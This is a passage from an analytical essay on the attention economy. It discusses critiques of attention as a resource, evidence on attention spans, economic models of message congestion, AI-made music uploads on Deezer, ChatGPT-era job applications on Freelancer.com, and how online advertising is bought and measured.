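Attention differs from labour in that a customer can turn on the tap to see whether the plumber fixed it, but an advertiser cannot directly observe whether a viewer noticed an advertisement. This difference is important because it means advertisers can buy only a chance of being noticed. Carrigan's objection therefore somewhat weakens loose claims about a market in attention, but firms can compete just as hard over a chance of attention as over attention itself, and insurers and bookmakers already trade in chances.

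Goldhaber's claim about money is more vulnerable to this objection, because it needs the metaphor to be almost literally true. Someone who receives money can spend it, and the person who receives it next can spend it again. As Goldhaber pointed out, a speaker can recommend a friend to the audience, but the listeners then decide whether to give the friend their attention. Carrigan also suspects that the word "economy" exaggerates the change by implying that a new economy is replacing the old one. Attention may simply have become more important within the existing economy, and so far that describes events better than Goldhaber's version does.

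### Attention as something shared, and as an experience

In the memo example, the 2,000 employees each come to work with some attention, and the only question is how they will use it. The literary scholar Yves Citton objects to this starting point in *The Ecology of Attention*, arguing that economists take individuals and their attention as given when they ought to ask how people become able to attend. Wark (2017) explains in *TL;DR* that Citton's "ecology" is the study of the settings that form attention, including schools, media and the company of other people.

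Many of Citton's examples involve joint attention, in which people attend partly because others are. A concert audience follows an event together, while dancers attend to one another. If pupils are bored in class, he thinks blaming them or their phones may be too simple, because the school, the teacher, the pupils and the phones all affect one another.

Adding up attention person by person leaves out how members of an audience affect one another. Goldhaber's audience of 300 gave a half-hour talk 150 hours of attention. If each of them then watched a recording alone at home, they would give it another 150 hours, but they would miss whatever they had got from one another's laughter and silence.

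But ecology and economics are compatible elsewhere. The number of fish in a bay depends on the water, the weather and the other species there, and the boats still compete for a limited catch. The comparison also shows the value of Citton's objection. A fleet can keep excellent records of its catch while it destroys the spawning grounds. Likewise, as Wark puts Citton's point, people who look only at measures of attention cannot know what keeps people able to attend. Citton blames the demand that value be countable, whereas Wark thinks the problem is more what gets counted. Scientists can measure climate change, for example, but those measurements have had little influence on economic decisions.

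Burnett, Loh and Schmidt (2026) make a historical version of the objection in *The Multi-Trillion-Dollar Battle for Your Attention Is Built on a Lie*. They argue that the idea of attention as a measurable quantity came out of laboratories, many of them working on military problems. During the Second World War, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied radar operators, who had to watch their screens for the faint specks that indicated submarines. He sat recruits in front of a clock whose hand occasionally jumped two steps at once, and after about 30 minutes they began to miss many of the jumps. Donald Broadbent, who succeeded him at Cambridge, depicted attention as a valve in a system of pipes. Burnett and colleagues think this research taught people to see themselves as machines for paying attention to machines. Kaletzky (2018), in *Idle Attentions*, a study of modern novels, blames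 industrial capitalism for training people to treat their attention as scarce and distraction as waste.

An idea can have a military or commercial origin and still be correct. Mackworth's recruits, for example, did miss the jumps. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz also criticize Broadbent's bottleneck metaphor, but on the narrower ground that everything in a bottle eventually gets out, whereas most of what reaches the senses is lost for good.

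Burnett and colleagues also rely on scarcity more than they admit. They want people to be able to take an undisturbed walk with a friend or get lost in a book, and they accuse technology companies of attacking that freedom. Much of their complaint depends on the fact that time spent scrolling is unavailable for anything else.

Dan Nixon is more accommodating in a 2018 essay for the online magazine *Aeon*, where he calls the attention economy a helpful narrative in a world of information overload. According to the summary in ArtsJournal's *We Measure Attention* (2018), he objects that attention is more fundamental than a resource because it joins people with the outside world. People can attend to something for a purpose, but also in an "exploratory" way, open to whatever they find. Nixon recommends strolls, galleries, records and moments of watching one's breath with no agenda.

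Yet people can run short of things they value for their own sake. A person may not think of the last summer with a dying parent as a means to anything, but it is still painfully limited. Economists can also allow for attention as an experience. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz call the pleasure or pain of attending to something "attention-based utility". A diner who attends to a good meal enjoys it more, and an embarrassing photograph hurts its subject almost entirely through being looked at. The January 2026 essay *If Your Attention Isn’t a Resource, What Is It?*, from Ever Not Quite, calls the resource view the wrong definition of attention, but its writer granted in a reply to a reader that there can be good reasons to treat attention as a resource for economic purposes.

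Citton and Nixon give little reason to doubt that attention is limited or that firms compete for it. Their arguments concern how to judge the results. If someone spends an extra hour a day on a service, the measured time is the same whether they spend it in absorbed conversation or miserable scrolling. Nor do their arguments show that Goldhaber was wrong to expect attention to replace money, since someone who shared their views could expect the same and be appalled by it.

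### Old alarms and shrinking attention spans

Popular writing about the attention economy often adds that this economy has damaged people's ability to concentrate. In *The Attention Crisis Is Just a Distraction* (*New Yorker*, January 2025), the historian Daniel Immerwahr points out that such worries are old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates argues that writing will ruin people's memories, and pianofortes and brightly coloured posters alarmed later critics. A century ago, the science-fiction writer Hugo Gernsback invented a wooden helmet to shut out distractions.

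Past false alarms do not show that the present alarm is mistaken. Hayes (2025), in *The Sirens' Call*, which Immerwahr discusses at length, concedes that the 1950s panic over comic books looks laughable now, but observes that the early warnings about smoking were right. Only evidence about attention itself can settle whether social media are more like comic books or smoking.

The best-known figures come from Gloria Mark, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine. She says in CNN's *Your attention span is shrinking, studies say. Here’s how to stay focused* (2023) that in 2004 her team found people spent an average of two and a half minutes on a screen before switching. The average later fell to about 75 seconds, and then to 47. At that rate, someone would switch about 77 times an hour, compared with 24 in 2004.

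In Awesome at Your Job's *How to Find Focus, Fight Distraction, and Boost Your Attention Span*, Mark explains that her team at first followed people with stopwatches and clicked whenever their attention switched. She stresses that these measurements are objective and that other researchers have replicated the result. But they count changes of screen, including opening a browser tab or moving between two documents. An accountant who checks a report against a spreadsheet may switch every 20 seconds while thinking only about the accounts for an hour. Mark's team later used digital tracking, and part of the measured fall in attention spans could come from software that registers switches an observer would miss.

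CNN also reports that people take about 25 minutes to refocus on a work project after being diverted from it. That cannot be true of every switch, because at 77 switches an hour people would never refocus. Still, frequent switching does seem harmful. Mark finds that people who switch rapidly make more errors, take longer over each task and feel more stress. They are also about as likely to interrupt themselves as to be interrupted by something else.

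An even more famous but weaker statistic comes from a 2015 marketing report by Microsoft Canada, which put the average human attention span at 8 seconds, down from 12 in 2000 and one second less than a goldfish's. The report's data reflected changing digital habits, not a limit on what people can do. There is also no evidence that goldfish have especially short attention spans.

The *Nature* feature reprinted by Scientific American separates people's capacity to concentrate from their everyday behaviour. It concludes that people switch tasks more often than they used to, but that controlled tests provide no convincing evidence of a decline in capacity. People who often use several media at once tend to be worse at ignoring irrelevant information, but they may have been more distractible to begin with. The neuroscientist Nilli Lavie worries that constant switching could eventually weaken the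 brain regions that control attention, though she has no data showing that it has.

The largest body of test results is in *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* (Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig, 2023), which combines 287 samples, with 21,291 people from 32 countries, who took the same pencil-and-paper test between 1990 and 2021. Each person has 20 seconds per line to cross out every letter d with exactly two dashes, among other d's and p's. Adults' concentration scores rose slightly over the period, while children's did not change significantly. Children made more errors in later years and may have worked somewhat faster, which the researchers interpret as more impulsive test-taking.

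The rise among adults disappeared when Andrzejewski and colleagues used a statistical method less sensitive to unusual samples, and also when they looked only at German-speaking countries. The increase in children's errors did not appear in the German-speaking samples either. So the study is better evidence against a large decline than for an improvement. The test also takes only about ten minutes, and a person might do well on it and still struggle to read a novel for an hour with a phone on the table.

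Immerwahr has his own evidence, though it is less direct. As The Week summarises it, American labour productivity has risen throughout the internet age, book sales are holding steady, and people watch dense television dramas and play 75-hour video games. Productivity is a poor guide, because better software can raise it even if its users concentrate less well. The long games are more persuasive, because people who spend 75 hours on one game can evidently sustain their interest in something.

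This objection seriously weakens the idea that the internet has broken people's ability to concentrate. But neither Simon's argument nor Goldhaber's depends on that idea, since both assume a fixed supply of attention.

The evidence may even give some support to the claim that competition for attention shapes markets. People now switch more often although their capacity has not changed, as one would expect if they had more tempting things to switch to, but we cannot tell from Mark's figures whether this is the cause. Immerwahr adds that technology firms often win customers by promising to reduce distraction. Google's text advertisements and mail filters, for instance, offered some relief from the pop-ups and spam of the early internet.

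## Competition among senders, and AI-made music as a test

Simon wrote mainly about receivers, but since about 2003 economists have also modelled the senders, asking how many an audience can support and how much they spend trying to reach it. The models predict what happens when messages become cheaper or can reach more people. Generative AI has made songs, letters and articles very cheap to produce, which provides an imperfect test of the models.

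### Falkinger's model

*Attention Economies* (Falkinger, 2003) describes a world of senders and receivers. Each receiver's attention depends on the total strength of the signals reaching them, not on who sends the signals or what the receiver likes or believes. Above some threshold, more signals make the receiver less attentive.

The senders might be firms, newspapers, political parties or networks of scientists. Each can reach at most a certain number of people, which depends on technology. Within that limit, a sender chooses whom to address and how strong a signal to send, for instance how loud or how frequent. A stronger signal costs more to produce, but sending it to one more person within reach costs nothing, as with an email to a mailing list. A sender gains more when its signal is stronger and when the person receiving it is more attentive.

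Senders target the people with the most attention to spare. Those people then receive more signals, so attention tends to even out across the population. Each sender strengthens its signal until a further increase would cost more than it would bring in. Each is too small to noticeably affect how attentive people are, so it ignores that effect, but together senders make people less attentive. Senders that cannot cover their costs close, and new ones enter as long as they can make a profit. Falkinger proves that, under some technical assumptions, exactly one number of senders and one level of attention satisfy these conditions.

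Senders with a wider reach, or with cheaper or more effective signals, outlast the others. An idea that everybody would appreciate can still disappear if nobody promotes it enough.

Falkinger's main result is that wider reach can reduce the number of senders in the world, which he calls global diversity, while increasing the number each person encounters, which he calls local diversity. This can happen when separate local audiences merge into one.

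### Four towns and their newspapers

Suppose four towns have 10,000 readers each, and the roads are so bad that no newspaper can deliver outside its own town. Each town has three papers, twelve in all, and every reader sees the three local ones. A paper costs $1,000 a week to produce and earns 10 cents a week from each reader, so it just breaks even. Then a railway opens, and every paper can reach all 40,000 readers at no extra cost.

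With four times as many readers, a paper can break even on 2.5 cents from each. But readers now see twelve papers instead of three. Suppose each paper's earnings per reader fall with the square of the number of papers. They drop to a sixteenth, about 0.6 cents, and every paper loses money. Papers close until six are left. That is twice the original three, so each paper earns a quarter of what it used to per reader, or 2.5 cents. The towns together now have half as many papers as before, and each reader sees twice as many.

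That outcome depends on how steeply earnings fall. If readers had a fixed amount of attention and divided it equally, each of the twelve papers would earn a quarter as much from each of four times as many readers, and all twelve would survive. If earnings fell only with the square root of the number of papers, the railway would allow 48 to survive. A fixed supply of attention, which both Simon and Goldhaber assumed, is therefore the boundary between losing papers and gaining them. Papers disappear only if crowding reduces the total attention each reader gives as well as dividing it among more papers. In the six-paper case, the papers together earn 15 cents a week from each reader, whereas three used to earn 30.

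Crowding might lead to the loss of papers if readers gave up and skimmed everything. Falkinger assumes that attention falls with exposure and leaves the psychology to others, so the model shows that this loss is possible but not that it is likely.

Papers can disappear more easily if the railway helps only some of them. Suppose it has room for one paper from each town, and readers divide a fixed amount of attention equally. The four papers on the train reach everyone and earn at least 7.5 cents a reader if they have the readers to themselves. A paper that stays in its own town still needs 10 cents a reader and cannot get it, so twelve papers become four, although each reader sees four instead of three. Falkinger proves more generally that the total number of senders falls if some senders gain reach or cheaper signals while some that were barely surviving do not. New technology often spreads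 unevenly, so this version seems more relevant to real markets. Falkinger also cites evidence from 2001 that the number of websites attracting large shares of people's time online had dropped substantially.

Cheaper production can have the opposite effect. If every paper's weekly cost fell from $1,000 to $500 before the railway came, a paper could cover its costs at 5 cents a reader, and a town whose readers divided a fixed amount of attention would support six papers instead of three. In Falkinger's example with identical senders, lower fixed costs likewise raise the number that survive. The model's prediction about AI therefore depends on which senders benefit. If AI lowers everyone's costs, there should be more senders, each with a smaller share of attention, but if it mainly strengthens those who are already strong, there may be fewer.

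### Twenty messages a day

In *Information Congestion*, Anderson and de Palma (2003) model junk mail, spam and telephone sales, where anyone who pays to send a message can compete for a person's attention. Unlike in Falkinger's model, receivers choose how much to read. Anderson and de Palma treat attention as a common resource, like a fishing ground open to every boat. Each extra message makes the others slightly less likely to be read, and its sender does not bear that loss.

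Suppose a person reads 20 messages a day, chosen at random because the messages look alike from outside, and each message read earns its sender 10 cents. Senders keep adding messages until the expected return on one more equals the cost of sending it. With *n* messages a day, that happens when

(20 / *n*) × $0.10 = cost per message.

At 5 cents a message, senders send 40 a day, and each message has a one in two chance of being read. If the cost falls to 1 cent, they send 200, and the chance falls to one in ten. Either way, the person reads 20 messages and the senders spend $2 a day, which is all that the person's attention is worth to them. The cheaper technology therefore leaves the senders no better off and gives the person 160 more messages to throw away.

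In the full model, some senders earn more from a message than others, so the most profitable ones keep a surplus. The person also decides how many messages to read based on how useful they are likely to be. When sending is cheap, senders who gain little from a sale send messages too. If their messages are also less useful to the person, the average message gets worse and the person reads fewer than 20. Raising the cost of sending can therefore increase the number of messages people read.

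Anderson and de Palma count four kinds of loss from congestion. Senders pay for messages that nobody reads, and people read messages they do not want. People also miss messages they would have wanted, and the senders of those messages lose the sales. When Anderson and de Palma wrote, Americans left nearly half of their 4 million tons of bulk mail unopened.

A charge for sending would reduce the waste. Bill Gates, whom Anderson and de Palma quote, suggested a penny or less per email. If each message costs 1 cent to produce and deliver, and the government adds a 4-cent stamp, senders send 40 messages, as they would if producing and delivering each one cost 5 cents. But only 40 cents of the $2 they spend goes on production and delivery. The government collects the other $1.60 and can spend it on something useful.

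But a stamp also stops messages that people want to receive but that earn the sender nothing, such as a notice about a lost cat. Even without a stamp, senders may send too few messages as well as too many, according to the published version, *Information congestion* (2009). A sender considers the profit from a message but not the recipient's gain.

Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006), in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, object that taxes block some valuable messages and let some harmful ones through. They propose an "attention bond", a sum set by the recipient that a stranger must put at risk to deliver a first message. In the version that Anderson and de Palma describe, the sender gets the money back only if the recipient likes the message. With a bond of 10 cents, a sender whose messages are liked by nine recipients in ten loses an average of 1 cent a message, while a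 spammer whose messages hardly anyone likes loses nearly 10. But if recipients could keep the forfeited money, they would have a reason to say they disliked every message.

### When inattention does no harm

Limited attention does not always make markets work badly, even though congestion wastes money. In *Inattentive Economies* (2025), Angeletos and Sastry start from the standard model of a competitive economy, where economists have long been able to prove that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. They then assume that people choose how closely to follow prices and other facts, and accept some mistakes to save effort. They find that a version of the old result still holds, however inattentive people are, as long as the cost of attention meets an "invariance condition".

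The effort of paying attention must depend only on how much people learn that matters for their decision, not on how the information reaches them. Suppose a shopper wants to know which of two phone plans is cheaper. If the condition holds, finding out takes the same effort whether each plan has one price or a dozen separate fees, so nobody else can make the comparison harder by adding irrelevant detail. The shopper may still choose the wrong plan, but only when avoiding the mistake would have taken more effort than it was worth.

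If the condition fails, other people's choices can make a market harder to follow, which Angeletos and Sastry call a cognitive externality. Regulating and simplifying markets may then make people better off. The condition is hard to meet, and it seems to have failed in Pinto and colleagues' experiment, where an irrelevant coloured circle slowed people down.

The result doesn't justify junk mail either, because Angeletos and Sastry's economy has no frictions apart from inattention, whereas the senders in the congestion example use a person's attention without paying for it. That free access causes the waste, as it does when a manager sends a memo to 2,000 employees. If senders had to pay for the attention they used, the waste might disappear even if attention stayed just as scarce.

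### AI-made music on Deezer

Since January 2025, the French music streaming service Deezer has used software to detect tracks made entirely by AI generators such as Suno and Udio. It publishes counts of uploads and listening, so one can compare how much AI music people upload with how much attention it gets.

Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* gives the earliest counts, and WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gives the share of uploads in April 2025. The later figures come from Deezer's announcements of September 2025, November 2025 and January 2026, and from Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Deezer, October 2026).

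| | AI-made tracks uploaded a day | Share of all uploads | Share of all streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | – | – |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | – |
| September 2025 | over 30,000 | 28% | – |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | about 0.5% |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | up to 3% |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days | 1–3% |

Uploads rose about ninefold in 21 months, and the congestion model predicts such a rise when songs become very cheap to make. Listening has not kept pace with uploads, but comparing AI-made music's half of uploads with its 1–3% of streams exaggerates the gap. Streams cover the whole catalogue, including decades of hits, and most new songs by human musicians probably get few listeners too. A fairer comparison would be with human-made tracks uploaded in the same months.

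AI-made tracks' share of streams also rose sharply between November 2025 and January 2026, probably too fast for a change in taste to explain. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI-made tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, depending on the month, compared with 8% of streams across the whole catalogue. AI-made tracks account for 10 to 30 of every 1,000 streams on Deezer. If the 85% figure still applies, perhaps only 2 to 5 of those involve a real listener.

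Fake listening can pay because artists share a limited pool of royalties, as WIPO explains. Suppose a service pays out $1,000 for 100,000 streams, or 1 cent each. If someone's bots add 25,000 streams and nobody notices, the rate falls to 0.8 cents, and the owner of the bots collects $200 that would have gone to others. Deezer excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from royalty payments, and believes fraud is the main reason people upload AI-made tracks.

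This makes Deezer a poor test of the models in one respect. The senders in both models want people's attention, whereas a fraudster needs only plays, which bots can supply. The low cost of AI music still matters to the fraudster, who can presumably spread fake plays thinly over thousands of tracks to make them harder to spot. But the fraud does not depend on AI, since even at the highest estimates, AI-made tracks account for only about a third of all fraudulent streams on Deezer.

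Deezer leaves AI-made tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, so the amount of genuine listening does not reliably measure demand either. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes the low share of streams to this exclusion. Listeners can still find the tracks by searching, but they are unlikely to search for a song they have never heard of.

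Some evidence suggests that AI music does better where services do not screen it. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one wholly AI-made track in their playlists. Most people do not seem to notice. In a survey of eight countries, 74% of people who use streaming services thought their playlists contained no such music, and in a blind test the year before, 97% could not tell two AI-made songs from a real one. But one track in a playlist of several hundred accounts for little attention, and people who move to Deezer may not be typical of listeners elsewhere.

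Deezer's figures cannot test Falkinger's main result because they count tracks, not uploaders, and one person with an AI generator can upload thousands of tracks. The figures do support the more modest prediction that cheaper production greatly increases the number of messages without a matching increase in attention, although Deezer itself keeps some attention away from AI-made tracks.

### Job applications after ChatGPT

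Fraud is less of a complication on Freelancer.com, a site where people hire freelancers for short jobs. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 small coding jobs posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew 2.7 million applications. A freelancer applies with a short written proposal and a price, and the employer hires at most one applicant.

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. Galdin and Silbert used clicks, rankings and arrival times to estimate that the number an employer considered rose from about 12 to 17. Employers did read more, unlike the person who always reads 20 messages, but the share of applications they considered fell by about 14 percentage points. An application's chance of success fell to 45% of its earlier level, almost exactly what one would expect when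 twice as many people compete for each job.

These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes in the market may have lengthened the lists, but AI is a plausible cause. Freelancer.com introduced its own AI tool for writing proposals in April 2023, and freelancers used it for 14% of the applications in the later period. Others could have used ChatGPT, which would not appear in the site's records.

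The number of people applying also rose, from about 92,000 to 134,000, although the later period was slightly shorter and had fewer jobs. This looks like the entry that Falkinger's model predicts when costs fall for everyone. But the number of senders in his model includes only those who survive, whereas 84% of the later applicants had applied at least once with no previous hires on the site, up from 71%, and many of them may have been wasting their time.

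The study also finds that messages can become less informative, a harm the congestion example leaves out. Writing a proposal for a particular job used to take effort, and Galdin and Silbert argue that better workers were more willing to make that effort. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal responded to the job description. Before ChatGPT, raising the score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, on jobs worth $30 to $250. By 2024, the same increase was worth about $15. Average scores had risen while the time spent on an application had fallen from 88 seconds to 65, and a high score no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job successfully.

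Galdin and Silbert then used the earlier data to simulate a market in which proposals revealed nothing about ability. Employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, but employers were very slightly better off because the lower wages made up for the weaker workers. The combined gains of workers and employers fell by only 1%. If the simulation is right, the main losers are good workers who can no longer show their ability, and their losses would be hard to see in a measure of total efficiency.

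### Who decides what gets through

In the congestion example, chance decides which 20 messages a person reads. Real services rarely choose at random. Freelancer.com, for example, ranks the applicants it shows to employers mainly by their reputation and past performance on the site, without considering the price or the proposal.

Employers also came to rely more on reputation. Among the applications they considered, a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth as much to them as a $28 lower price before ChatGPT, and a $46 lower price by 2024. This is sensible when anyone can produce a good proposal, but it is hard on newcomers, who need a first job to earn a reputation. It may not help employers much either. In Galdin and Silbert's model, what employers could see about a worker apart from the proposal, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

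Anderson and de Palma give one reason why a company in this position might do a good job. A profit-seeking monopoly gatekeeper, which controls access to an audience, has to limit clutter or the audience will leave. In their model, it performs better than a system in which each person charges senders for access, as long as unwanted messages are only a moderate nuisance. But it also matters how the gatekeeper makes money. Freelancer.com offers its AI writing tool to workers who pay at least $10 a month for membership, so it earns money from making applications easier to write as well as from helping employers deal with them.

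Deezer sorts by origin instead of reputation. It excludes from recommendations every track that its software identifies as wholly AI-made, good or bad, while a dull song by a human musician remains eligible. The company puts the software's accuracy at 99.8% and says it misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI-made tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones. On a day with 90,000 of each, it would miss about 180 AI-made tracks and wrongly flag fewer than 9 human-made ones. Even at that low rate, it could wrongly flag some 3,000 human-made tracks over a year.

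In July 2026 Deezer announced that it would also delete AI-made tracks used for fraud or not streamed for at least six months. The second rule is partly circular, because a track that Deezer never recommends is less likely to get the stream that would prevent its deletion. Deezer also has a commercial interest, since it licenses its detection software to other companies.

Charging for uploads would be a cruder filter, but it would not require anyone to judge how a song was made. At $1 a track, a songwriter would pay $10 to upload a ten-song album, and the people uploading 90,000 AI-made tracks a day would pay a total of $90,000 a day. Fraudsters who expected to make more than $1 from a track would pay the fee, so Deezer would still have to look for fake streams.

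In October 2026 Deezer promised that, before the end of the year, it would let users filter AI-made tracks, albums and artists out of their search results. In its latest survey, 41% of people who use streaming services wanted to filter out wholly AI-made music, while 61% said they would listen to some at least once out of curiosity. Curious listeners who leave the filter off will still have to search for the music, because Deezer will not recommend it.

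## How advertisers buy attention and what they get

Deezer and Freelancer.com mostly decide for themselves which songs and applicants people see first. Search engines and social media also choose most of what they show, but they sell the remaining places to advertisers, usually in an automatic auction that ends before the page loads.

### From bid to screen

Suppose a shop wants to advertise running shoes on Facebook and Instagram. *Learning, Sophistication, and the Returns to Advertising* (Tadelis, Hooton and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. The shop tells Meta, which owns both services, the campaign's goal, such as more sales. It supplies pictures or a video, sets a budget and chooses an audience, perhaps women aged 30 to 40 who have clicked on advertisements for trainers. Whenever someone in that audience reaches a place for an advertisement, the shop competes with other advertisers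 to fill it.

An advertiser can win with a lower bid per click if its advertisement is more likely to be clicked. Suppose advertiser A bids $2 a click, and the platform predicts that 1% of people who see A's advertisement will click. A thousand impressions, or showings, should then produce 10 clicks, worth $20. Advertiser B bids only $1 a click but has a predicted click rate of 3%, which makes its bid worth $30 per thousand impressions. B therefore wins and, under a second-price rule, pays just enough to match A's $20, or about 67 cents for each of its 30 expected clicks.

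If the platform had ranked the two by bid alone, A would have won and paid B's bid of $1 a click, or $10 for ten clicks. In this example, predicting clicks therefore doubles the platform's revenue, and users see an advertisement that interests more of them.

Paying by the click also divides the risk between the platform and the advertiser. If only 1% of people click on B's advertisement, the platform earns $6.67 per thousand impressions instead of $20. If many people click but nobody buys, B still pays for the clicks.

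Real auctions are more complicated, and their rules vary. Many search engines auction several places at once under a "generalized" second-price rule. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes an experiment on a platform that uses this rule. Some users saw one advertisement per search and others saw several. Google's exchange for advertisements on other companies' websites switched in 2019 to a first-price rule, under which the winner pays its own bid. This gives advertisers a reason to bid less than a place is worth to them.

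### An opportunity to be noticed

Winning the auction does not ensure that anyone sees the advertisement. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, point out that a user may scroll past it too quickly, stop scrolling before reaching it or lose the connection. The server that sends the advertisement may still record an impression.

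Advertisers therefore often ask for "viewable" impressions. The usual definition comes from the *Viewable Ad Impression Measurement Guideline* (2015) of the Media Rating Council, an American body that sets standards for measuring audiences. An ordinary display advertisement is viewable if at least half its pixels are on the screen for one continuous second. A genuine click counts as a view even if the advertisement fails this test, but moving the mouse over it generally does not. A 2026 explainer from PPC Land, a trade news site, gives the same threshold, with an optional 30% of pixels for very large banners. Video needs two continuous seconds, which can come from any part of the advertisement, according to *Anatomy of a Video Impression* (2024) from IAB, the online advertising industry's main trade body.

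A banner at the bottom of a recipe meets the viewability standard if half of it is visible for one second, even if the reader is looking only at the recipe. A banner that someone reads in 0.9 seconds doesn't count, because it wasn't on screen long enough. In AdExchanger's *Defining Viewability*, Sherrill Mane, then the IAB's head of research, called viewability an opportunity to be seen, which "can't tell you if an ad worked or not".

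The industry would like to sell something closer to attention itself. IAB and MRC's *Attention Measurement Guidelines* (2025) are meant to standardise how firms measure it, so that advertisers will trust the results and spend more. But most advertisers ultimately want sales, and they can tell whether advertising increases sales without knowing who looked at what, if they can compare people who could see an advertisement with similar people who could not.

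### eBay switches off its advertisements

In 2012 the economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis ran experiments on eBay's search advertising, published in 2015 as *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*. eBay had been paying for links that appeared when people searched for "eBay". It stopped paying for them on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine but continued on Google. About 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free search results, because people who search for "eBay" generally want to go to eBay.

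The economists then tested eBay's advertisements that appeared when people searched for products, by switching them off in about 30% of American media markets and comparing sales there with sales elsewhere. They estimated that the advertisements raised sales by less than 1%, too little to distinguish from zero. Their best estimate was that each dollar of advertising brought in about 37 cents in revenue. A conventional statistical analysis, without an experiment, had put the return at more than 1,600%.

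The conventional analysis overstated the effect of eBay's search advertisements because people who are about to buy something also search for it, and so see more advertisements. The advertisements did influence new and occasional customers, but eBay spent most of the money on clicks by regular customers, who would have bought from it anyway.

A little-known business may gain much more from advertising than a well-known one. In *Which Firms Gain from Digital Advertising?*, Dai, Kim and Luca (2023) gave 7,209 randomly chosen restaurants three months of free advertising on the review site Yelp. Signs that people intended to visit rose by 7% to 19%, depending on the measure, and the number of reviews rose by 5%. Independent restaurants gained more than others, as one would expect if advertising works partly by telling people that a business exists.

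### Experiments on Meta

Meta's experiments are far larger than eBay's, and they suggest that advertisements on Meta do bring in customers. But Meta sells this advertising, and its employees took part in all the experiments described here.

Wernerfelt and colleagues studied 70,909 campaigns during one week in autumn 2021. Within a small slice of each campaign's audience, they withheld the advertisement from a randomly chosen tenth of the people. When the campaign won an auction for one of those people, Meta sent the runner-up's advertisement instead. The difference in purchases between the two groups shows how many customers the campaign gained.

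The median campaign cost $38.16 for each customer the advertiser would not otherwise have had. The cheapest tenth of campaigns cost less than $5.86 per customer, and the most expensive tenth cost more than $241.95. These figures exclude the many campaigns with too few purchases for Meta's software to learn from, and including them raises the cost. Wernerfelt and colleagues also could not count purchases in physical shops, and counting those would lower it.

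They also tested having Meta show the same advertisements to the people most likely to click instead of those most likely to buy. The median cost per extra customer rose to $49.93, or only about 20 extra customers for $1,000. If clicks were a good measure of useful attention, the change should have made little difference.

Whether $38 is a good price depends on how much a customer is worth. Tadelis, who had worked on the eBay study, and his colleagues ran an experiment with over 200,000 American advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. They found that each dollar of advertising brought in $3.31 of revenue on average. A shop that keeps 25 cents of every dollar of sales after paying for its goods would earn back about 83 cents of each advertising dollar, losing 17 cents. It would need to keep about 30 cents to break even. In the experiment, experienced advertisers had higher returns, but only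 if they kept updating their campaigns.

Few advertisers run experiments, so most have to judge their campaigns in other ways. In *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023, revised April 2026) measured how inaccurate this can be, using 998 experiments that large American advertisers ran on Meta between November 2019 and March 2020, with 52.5 billion impressions. A common method, last-click attribution, credits a sale to the last advertisement the buyer clicked on, for example within the previous seven days. On average, it overstated the extra sales and other results per dollar of advertising by a third.

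An error of a third is much smaller than eBay's, but it varies between campaigns, so an advertiser can't apply the same correction to all of them. Last-click figures ranked the campaigns well but accounted for only 19% of the variation in what the campaigns achieved per dollar. A model trained on other experiments to predict real results from last-click figures accounted for 88%. Gordon and colleagues also found that an advertiser judging whether a campaign was worth its cost would be wrong in 12% to 20% of cases with last-click figures, and in 8% to 12% with the model.

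These advertisers had chosen to run experiments, so they may have been unusually careful. The data also predate Apple's 2021 change that made it easier for iPhone users to refuse tracking, which must have made sales harder to trace.

Facebook's users seem to lose little from seeing advertisements. For years the company kept advertisements out of the news feeds of a random group of users. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, studied 53,083 users and found that those without advertisements valued Facebook no more than those with them. People may hardly mind the advertisements, or may find enough useful products through them to offset the annoyance. For Facebook at least, this supports Evans's view that users get a good bargain, although the study could not include people who had already left because of the advertisements.

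### Hwang's subprime comparison

In *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020), Tim Hwang argued that online attention is worth much less than advertisers pay for it. He mainly criticized programmatic advertising, in which software automatically buys and sells ad space, often across thousands of websites. Hwang compared it to the American mortgage market before 2008. Banks had bundled home loans into standard securities, which made bad loans hard to tell from good ones, and most of the people who knew about the problem made their living selling the securities. A viewable impression is also a standard unit, and it can be anything from a careful look at an ad to a glimpse of half a banner.

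Hwang thought the quality of what advertisers bought was often terrible. Young people rarely click on advertisements. "Click farms" produce fake clicks, and in "domain spoofing" a seller passes off a worthless website as a respectable one. Agencies and platforms have "systemic incentives to oversell", a phrase quoted in the Publishers Weekly review of his book, *Subprime Attention Crisis*. According to a review on the law site Jotwell, middlemen can take as much as 70% of what an advertiser pays. Hwang expected the market to crash once buyers noticed these problems, taking down the free services that depend on advertising. He told Solis, in *One Weird Trick for Destroying the Digital Economy*, that deflating the market deliberately would be better.

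Fraud alone does not make a price too high. If an advertiser would pay $10 for a thousand real impressions but knows that a fifth of those on sale are fake, it will pay $8 per thousand. The price is too high only if buyers underestimate the fraud or overestimate what real impressions do for them. eBay overestimated the effect of its ads for years, despite having plenty of data and good economists. Meta's larger advertisers would also overestimate, though by less, if they trusted last-click figures.

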